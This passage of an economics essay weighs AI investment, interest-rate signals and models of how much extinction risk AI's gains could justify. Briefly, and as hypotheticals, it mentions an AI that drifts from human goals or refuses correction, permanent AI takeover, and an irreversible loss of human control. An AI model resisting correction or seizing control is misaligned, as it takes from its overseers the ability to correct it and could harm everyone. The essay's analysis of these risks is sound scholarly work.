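The five firms in that study are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The firms' own forecasts and analysts' estimates put the total for 2026 at about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. These totals are worldwide and include warehouses and offices as well as AI data centres.

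The firms' spending plans kept growing during the year. The study's 2026 forecasts for the four firms other than Oracle add up to $690 billion. By October those four planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that, by Bloomberg's count, the five firms' commitments to future spending passed $3 trillion late that month. The count includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

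If the $755 billion of spending for 2026 buys assets that last six years, and investors want a 10% annual return, the assets must bring in roughly $173 billion a year after running costs. A second year of equal spending would double that to $347 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion, before any costs. AI revenue could reach the required amounts if it keeps multiplying as it has, but not if it levels off soon.

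*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is an early test of how well anyone can predict this spending. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written soon afterwards, summarises its financial forecasts. Within about a year, the leading AI company would be worth $1 trillion on revenue of only $26 billion, and data-centre investment would reach $500 billion a year. The essay called this somewhat unrealistic. The five firms' spending passed $500 billion a year as it rose from $381 billion in 2025 to about $755 billion in 2026. A few months after the forecast date, Anthropic had a market value of $1.5 trillion and was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $52 billion a year.

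The essay made a competing forecast that investors would lose patience within 12 to 18 months, forcing AI companies to put products ahead of research. It correctly predicted that companies would find paying customers. But spending on data centres roughly doubled, and at the end of that period Anthropic, still making an operating loss, sold $81.3 billion of shares in its IPO. The essay had rated Anthropic's prospects well below OpenAI's because OpenAI had the stronger consumer brand. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at the time, and the IPO valued it at about 24 times as much.

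So the more dramatic forecast, *AI 2027*, was closer to the truth about what companies would spend and earn. That should make an investor slower to dismiss it as fantasy, but the scenario could be right about both and still be wrong about growth in the wider economy.

### What interest rates should do if AI transforms the economy

Share prices are hard to interpret as forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that the winning company might not be listed, and that a government might take its profits. Faster growth would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, so share prices could rise or fall. They prefer to use the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation.

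Their argument starts with someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it and spend the proceeds next year. In a simple model, the rate that makes the two equally attractive is

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v.

The first term, ρ, is impatience. A person who would rather have things sooner needs a reward for waiting.

The second term reflects the expected growth of consumption, g. People who expect to be richer next year will get less out of an extra dollar then, so they need a higher rate to make saving worthwhile. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, a person whose consumption rises by 2% values an extra dollar about 2% less.

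The third term, δ, is the yearly chance of extinction. People can't spend their savings if humanity goes extinct, so they need a higher interest rate to be willing to save when that chance is higher.

Uncertainty about future growth, measured by the variance of growth, v, lowers the interest rate. A dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so people who are less sure of their future save more, and lenders accept a lower return.

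The table shows this calculation with invented figures for an ordinary economy and for one that AI is transforming. Impatience is 1% and γ is 1 in both. The standard deviation of growth, which is the square root of v, is 2% in the ordinary economy and 10% in the one AI is transforming.

| Term | Ordinary economy | Economy transformed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 1% | 1% |
| Expected growth | 2% | 5% |
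| Yearly chance of extinction | 0 | 0.5% |
| Uncertainty | −0.02% | −0.5% |
| Real interest rate | 2.98% | 6% |

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is very close to the rate for the ordinary economy. In Chow and colleagues' more extreme example, with the same impatience and γ and no uncertainty, growth of 30% a year would mean a real rate of 31%.

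However, the yield is a poor way to detect possibilities that investors consider unlikely. If they gave the transformed economy a one-in-ten chance of starting now and lasting, the ten-year rate would be only about 3.2%, and many other things could account for a difference that small. A government also couldn't tell from a high rate whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction, because when γ is 1, an extra percentage point of either growth or extinction risk raises the rate by the same amount.

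Uncertainty can also keep interest rates from rising much even when investors expect fast growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because so much could go wrong. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about three percentage points.

### Have investors been expecting a transformation?

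Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first applied this reasoning in their essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is known. They noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Their later paper tests the link between growth and interest rates by comparing forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with real interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds from 14 countries and ordinary bonds from a larger group. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, so interest rates mostly move for other reasons. The sample also contains no growth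 close to 30%, and the relationship might not hold at that level.

Some evidence supports the other half of the argument, that people save less when they expect to die soon. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, and the people it reached saved more and spent more on education. But this evidence concerns individual deaths, and people who expect their children to outlive them may still save for those children.

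Chow and colleagues describe two further conditions under which interest rates would stay low despite rapid growth. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone does not make an extra dollar less valuable. An extra dollar could also keep its value if AI kept inventing new things worth buying. A person in 1900 with a modern income could not have bought antibiotics, and people who are rich in 2040 might likewise be able to buy valuable things that do not exist today.

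The US ten-year real rate has risen about 1.3 percentage points since the original essay, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% now. With γ at 1, a 1.3-point rise in expected growth would be enough to explain this, but there are many competing explanations. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes analysts who partly blame heavy borrowing by technology companies for a jump in long-term yields in May. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, similarly point to the growing supply of long-term debt that pays for data centres. If they are right, AI is raising rates because companies need money now, whether or not the investments ever pay off.

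*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell in early November over fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved, although the prospect of less borrowing should have lowered them. But *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points on 15 October, during an earlier AI scare, even though two inflation reports had come in high. Two episodes in a month of busy markets are weak evidence for either explanation.

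The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the rise in Treasury yields during 2026 and, in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), attributes much of it to expectations of higher short-term interest rates. This doesn't settle whether investors expect a payoff from AI, since they might expect higher short-term rates because of faster growth or a stricter central bank.

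### Bond yields around the release of new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how bond yields moved when new models came out. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If news of AI progress raises expectations of growth or extinction, yields should rise.

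Instead, long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the movement began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Random dates gave a change as large only about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. The figure was 13% for a 30-day window, which is weak evidence against chance. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, but not around the 13 after which they expected it later. Dropping any single release did not change the pattern much.

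In the simple equation, rates fall if investors become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction or less certain about the future. (Limitless plenty would have the same effect as extinction, since nobody would need their savings.) Andrews and Farboodi estimate that uncertainty played little part, which leaves growth and extinction. With γ at 2, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, to explain the fall in rates. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about one in four over a decade. That chance alone would have put the real interest rate above its actual level at the end of 2022.

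Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and discuss explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. One is that if AI enriches people who own risky assets, people who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But in Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own capital before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well in advance. Reasonable models of unequal gains can therefore predict either higher or lower interest rates.

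A second explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, argues that growth makes the US government better able to pay its creditors because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year slower reduces revenue by $572 billion over a decade, but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account.

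On that estimate, a fall in yields of 0.1 percentage points after a model release would correspond to a rise in expected growth of about 0.014 percentage points a year. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a fall of similar size corresponds to a drop in expected growth of 0.049 percentage points. The fall in yields could therefore reflect either optimism or pessimism about AI, depending on which model is right.

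Some evidence weighs against the government-debt explanation. If investors had come to see US debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this. Kung and Paron also acknowledge that Congress might respond to the extra revenue by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

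The pattern may depend on which models one counts. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 releases, about half of them "open-weight" models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to use them. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back. With so few releases, the disagreement could easily result from method or chance.

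### AI shares as insurance against AI

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who buy AI shares because they fear that AI will take their income. If it does, the shares should pay well when their owners most need money, as fire insurance pays out after a fire. People will pay extra for such an asset even if its average return is low, so high prices for AI shares need not mean that buyers expect AI to be good for them.

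In the model's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by a quarter. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while dividends from other shares rise to only 1.2 times.

The table shows how many years' worth of current dividends investors would pay for each kind of share.

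| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that the leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In this model, a 1% annual chance of an AI disaster is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to dividends, because investors buy them as insurance. A greater risk of extinction lowers their price, since the insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect. The high price comes largely from fear, though an investor who saw only the price might think the market was confident about AI.

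The premium depends on investors being unable to buy the stakes that gain most from the leap, such as founders' shares and stakes in companies that do not exist yet. If investors could buy those, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's share sale let the public invest in one more leading developer, so the model may explain less of today's prices than it would have when nearly all of these developers were private. However, founders and early investors still hold most of Anthropic.

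Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests for the paper. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced everything after his preface, including the proofs and calculations, and he then corrected a few errors by hand. Chen says that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written because his outline specified the wrong assumptions, and that the agents assigned to find faults missed it. This error does not affect the share prices in the table. The larger uncertainty is whether real investors think this way, which the model assumes but does not test.

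### High prices that finance their own justification

Investors often ask whether AI shares are a bubble or whether future profits justify their price. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2025, revised February 2026), Caballero argues that the answer may depend on whether investors keep believing in AI.

First, investors become optimistic and share prices jump. Once the market values a data centre at more than it costs to build, companies can sell shares to raise money for more data centres. Normally each additional machine earns less than the one before, because there are not enough workers to use it. AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so for a time the return on new investment does not fall.

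As AI does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of their income than workers do. The extra savings eventually push interest rates down. An asset that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when investors require a 5% return but $200 when they require 2.5%. Lower rates can therefore justify the high prices that started the boom, so investors need not have been irrational to pay them.

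This sequence would also explain why interest rates need not fall at first. Early in the boom, companies are still competing for resources to invest, and people are raising their spending to match their new wealth. Rates drop sharply only later, when the savings of the newly rich outweigh both. Today's high yields are therefore compatible with the theory, but they are also compatible with the ordinary explanations.

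The economy can also settle in a second state, with less capital, little or no AI and higher interest rates. If investors lose confidence partway through the boom, share prices fall, companies stop building and the expected savings never appear. The pessimists are then right, even if the technology had not changed when the panic began. Even a well-run company could fail because investors lost confidence in the others.

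Caballero presents this as a possibility and does not claim it describes the current boom. The theory assumes that firms can expand quickly but not instantly, and that the owners of capital save a growing share of their wealth. If either assumption fails, optimism alone cannot move the economy from one state to the other. An investor who accepts the theory has to forecast both what AI will be able to do and how long other investors will stay confident.

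## How much risk of extinction the gains could justify

A government that knew how fast AI would make the economy grow, and how likely it was to kill everyone, would still have to decide whether the growth was worth the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked through this decision with two small models. He wanted to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, not to settle whether anyone should build advanced AI.

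### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, a planner acting for everyone can switch on an advanced AI and later switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly chance of extinction, d. After that both the growth and the danger stop, and survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. The planner picks the number of years, T, with the highest expected utility:

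EU = e^(−dT) × u(c)

Here e^(−dT) is the chance of surviving T years, c is consumption after T years, and u(c) is the utility of living for a year at that level of consumption. Being dead has a utility of zero. Population and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the value of every choice of T by the same factor.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g, but with probability d it destroys everything. The planner should therefore stop once

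v(c) = g/d,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates today's v from the value of a statistical life, which is the sum that people or governments pay per death prevented, about $10 million in US policy. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000, which makes v about 6.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let v be the value of what extinction would destroy, measured in years of consumption. At first v is 6, so running the AI for another year brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. The planner runs the AI until v reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so the planner never switches the AI on. The break-even risk at the start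 is about 1.7% a year.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

He measures consumption, c, relative to today's level and sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With log utility (γ = 1), v is 6 + ln c. For v to reach 10, ln c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, during which humanity has a one-in-three chance of going extinct. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so consumption only has to rise by a factor of 11/7.

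| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

By comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody could measure a yearly risk of extinction accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%. Yet a planner with log utility would use the AI for 40 years if the risk were 1% and not at all if it were 2%.

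The planner in this model also has to choose between risky growth and no growth. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, Houlden (2024) lets the economy grow by 2% a year after the planner turns the AI off, and spreads the risk over time. For a planner with γ close to 1, these changes cut the period of use from 37 years to 15. The AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would also destroy the growth that would have happened without it. With log utility and a discount rate of r, the planner should stop when v reaches 8 − 0.02/r. This threshold is 7.5 at a discount rate of 4% and 6 at a rate of 1%. Since v is already 6, a planner with a 1% discount rate would not start using the AI.

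### A single gamble

People may be unable to switch off a superintelligence after four and a half years. In Jones's second model, the planner adopts the AI permanently or never, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The planner adds up utility over all future years at an effective discount rate of 2%, made up of 1% for impatience, after an allowance for births, and 1% for the share of people who die each year.

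With γ = 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, so it falls short of 7 by 1/c, which shrinks as people get richer. If everyone had a utility of 7 forever, the total at a 2% discount rate would be 7/0.02 = 350. From this the planner subtracts the discounted total of the shortfalls, which is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with 2% annual growth without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with 10% growth with AI.

Welfare without AI = 350 − 25 = 325

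Welfare with AI = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The planner adopts the AI if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Infinite consumption would remove the last 8.3 but add nothing else, so the acceptable risk becomes 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

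Longer lives would justify far more risk. Suppose the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, and welfare with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458. The planner would then accept a 29% risk of extinction. Almost all of this increase comes from lower mortality, since the acceptable risk would still be 26% if growth stayed at 2%. Mortality matters more than growth because higher consumption can make each year of life only a little better, while a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting.

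| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

A planner with γ = 2 who believed the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be almost indifferent to an AI that only made people richer, but would readily gamble on one that also doubled their lifespan. Even a one-in-ten chance that a successful AI halves mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 8%, a larger increase than infinite consumption would produce.

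This argument for taking the risk depends on superintelligence being the only way to get the longer lives. If weaker and safer AI could halve mortality by itself, the world without superintelligence would be worth 438 instead of 325. Superintelligence would then add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would drop to 4.3%. A government that wants AI mainly for medicine therefore has good reason to find out first how much existing systems can improve it.

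### How good a year of life can get

With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and more consumption cannot raise it above 7. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Log utility has no ceiling, so a planner promised infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls that result unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

Some of the support for a ceiling comes from how people behave. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and report that most estimates for individuals are above 1. But researchers estimate γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and risk, none of which involved a 55-fold rise in consumption. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their formula uses one number for both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much risk of extinction they will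 accept, though these attitudes need not go together.

New inventions could also raise the ceiling. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are more things worth buying. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling in the γ = 2 example from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 17%. Raising the ceiling by one point matters more in this example than having an infinite quantity of today's goods, and there is no obvious way to forecast how much the ceiling will rise.

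The formula also gives different answers for rich and poor people. Someone in that example with half the average American's consumption would accept a 10% risk for faster growth, while someone with twice the average would accept 2.4%. Jones argues more generally that poor people have more to gain from growth and so more reason to gamble. But at very low levels of consumption, the formula becomes absurd. It gives life a negative value below a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that. This makes it a poor basis for a decision on behalf of the world, though it may be a fair guide to how Americans trade money against danger.

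By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be more cautious than most, since they already have nearly everything money can buy. Growiec and Prettner, however, think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and chief executives whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and who may feel that their rivals leave them no choice.

### Two models with very different answers

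Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones about AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the important decisions. Their main case assumes that γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The maximum is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with γ = 2, which is thousands of times lower than Jones's figure.

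Most of the gap comes from the different values assigned to a year of life. Jones sets the value at 6 years of consumption to match US policy. Growiec and Prettner match no such figure and instead assume that life has no value at a consumption level of 1. They then put in today's consumption, which their results imply is about 47,000. In effect, life in their model is worth living on little more than a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million at $40,000 a year.

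If the planner set the value of life at 6, as Jones does, and kept all of Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their main result is therefore much less robust than their tables suggest, because the tables vary growth, impatience and γ but not the value of life. Someone could defend a very high value of life when the risk is extinction, on the grounds that people's wages and purchases do not reflect what humanity as a whole would lose. But they would need to argue for that value directly, because the acceptable risk depends so heavily on it.

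Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner also allow for delayed extinction. An AI might start with goals that suit humans and drift away from them, or refuse correction after people discover a mistake. If extinction were certain to follow, the planner in their main case would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that point has about 0.28% of the total weight, so this is nearly the same result in another form.

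The planner in that case never builds the AI if the yearly danger rises without limit as the economy grows. Utility has almost reached its ceiling, so at some point each year adds more risk than enjoyment. A danger that rises and then levels off is acceptable only if it levels off below about 0.009% a year.

### Whether extinction is worse than many separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

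Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why the risk of individual death might differ from the risk of extinction. If 1% of people die each year and as many are born, the population is the same size after a century. If instead there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, there is only about a 37% chance that anyone is alive after a century. A wholly selfish person has no reason to distinguish the two risks, and discounts the future by the sum of the death rate and the extinction rate. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves subtracts the birth rate from that sum. When births match deaths, only the extinction rate is left, because children can make up for an individual's death but not for the end of the species.

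A planner who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it causes can count an extra loss on top of the lives. If that loss is 325, the value of the whole future without AI in Jones's example, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. For an AI that also halves mortality, it falls from 29% to 17%. Doubling the badness of extinction therefore roughly halves the acceptable risk, but large medical benefits can still justify a large risk. The size of the extra loss is a moral judgement and can't be inferred from market prices.

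The "paradox" in the title is that people who expect extinction discount the future more, so they have less reason to pay for preventing it. Harris explains in *Summary* that the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion, that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year for other reasons. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present life, and removing the risk doubles that to 100. With a 4% risk, the future is worth 20 years, and cutting the risk by one point raises that only to 25, because another disaster will probably come along anyway. Removing the whole 4% would add 80. The paradox therefore applies to small reductions in a danger that mostly remains. If superintelligence is a single dangerous step after which humanity is fairly safe, getting that step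 right is worth more when the step is more dangerous.

Jones's calculation also leaves out existential catastrophes in which nobody dies. If AI permanently took all power from humans but kept them healthy and rich, his planner would count this as a success. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, aggregate utility and survival leave much of what makes a good life unspecified. Counting permanent loss of control as even half as bad as extinction could make the acceptable level of AI risk much lower, since people who fear a takeover often think humans might survive it.

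### Discounting the future

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the future accepts less extinction risk in exchange for wealth. In the example with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. At a rate of zero, the planner accepts no risk. Even without AI, a few centuries of 2% growth would bring utility close to its ceiling, so AI only makes those gains arrive sooner, while extinction would destroy all of them.

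With log utility, patience can instead raise the acceptable risk. In Growiec and Prettner's comparison of 30% growth with 1.75%, the gap between the two futures widens forever, and a planner who discounts less gives more weight to the later years, when the gap is larger. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

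Jones found a reversal even with a ceiling on utility, if AI also halves mortality. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the same increase in patience raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In his model, the planner counts everyone's utility and the birth rate is fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When the future counts almost as much as the present, that extra growth outweighs almost any other consideration.

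The result does not depend on permanent population growth. Jones gives a second example in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double it.

In both examples, longer lives mean more people. If families had fewer children as lifespans grew, so that the population stayed the same, doubling lifespans would add no years of life in total. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then have almost no reason to risk extinction, with or without the medical gains. Average utilitarians, who care about how well off people are on average rather than how many there are, would reach the same conclusion even if the population grew. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have become richer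 and healthier, so Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate is doubtful over centuries.

### Whose lives count

People alive now would still gain from a longer life, whatever happened to total wellbeing. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose count, while on the impersonal view everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will exist only if humanity survives.

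The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He objects to comparisons with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. A closer comparison, he argues, is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

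(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. (Bostrom's paper mostly concerns when to launch, a question for the section on waiting.)

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Discounting future years also lowers it. With the same death rates and a discount rate of 3%, the 97% becomes about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much. Both figures are still much higher than most estimates of the danger, so someone who cares only about people now alive and believes in the medical benefits has a strong case for going ahead. But many living people also care about having descendants or about humanity continuing after them, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

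The impersonal view can reverse the conclusion. An extra 1,360 years for each of eight billion people is about 11 trillion years of life. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, extinction would destroy 800 trillion such years. At a risk above about 1.3%, the expected loss would exceed the present generation's gain. A higher risk could be justified only if future people also benefited, and they might get those benefits from a safer system built later. Much of the disagreement over whether to hurry is therefore moral, and better forecasts of AI would not resolve it.

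### Existing dangers and progress on safety

So far we have assumed that the world without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if dangerous technology already exists, halting technological progress is also risky. Faster progress can bring protective inventions sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on safety.

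Removing other extinction risks could raise the cutoff, the highest acceptable risk from AI, a good deal. Suppose in Jones's γ = 2 example the world without AI has a yearly extinction risk of one in 1,000, which a successful AI would remove. The cutoff then rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner doubt that the existing danger is large enough to matter. They think natural disasters alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. If that leaves 3,000 years, the yearly risk is one in 3,000 and the cutoff rises only to 6.5%. AI might also increase those other dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen.

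The planner may also be able to make the AI safer before using it. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, and asks whether a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. A planner with a higher γ is more cautious and would run the AI for only a short time, so a slightly lower yearly risk does not make up for the delay. Houlden later found a mistake in the calculation for pauses of any length. After the correction, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where it was not in the original.

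A five or ten percent improvement in safety may be far too small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger AI and safety research. The numbers are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way.

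In Gan's alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same path to stronger AI. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power to keep to the original pace, instead of half, and can spend the rest on further safety work. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

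Gan does not weigh the lost service against the lower risk, but Jones's cutoffs allow a rough comparison if loss of control is as bad as extinction. With γ = 2, no version of the AI in Jones's table justifies a 75% risk. An 8% risk is too high for an AI that only makes people richer, but well below the 29% limit for one that also doubles their lifespan. The plan depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan calls "one number that nobody knows".

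## Ruin, unlimited losses and very small probabilities

Jones's calculations treat extinction as a finite loss and average it with the gains. Some writers think this method fails when a loss is permanent or unlimited, or when a tiny chance of something vast outweighs everything else. Several of them want governments to stop averaging and follow a rule that puts safety first.

### Losses that end the game

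In probability theory, ruin is a loss that prevents all later choices, as when a gambler loses their last coin. Suppose a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half. Staking everything multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 on average, so a gambler who cares only about the average will do it every round. After ten rounds the average is about 58 times the starting sum, but all of that comes from the 1-in-1,024 chance of winning every round, and otherwise the gambler has nothing.

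Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each new generation of AI carried a separate 1% risk of extinction, the total risk over 50 generations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A regulator who judged each generation by itself might find 1% acceptable every time and never notice the total. Keeping the total to 5% would require limiting the risk from each generation to about 0.1%.

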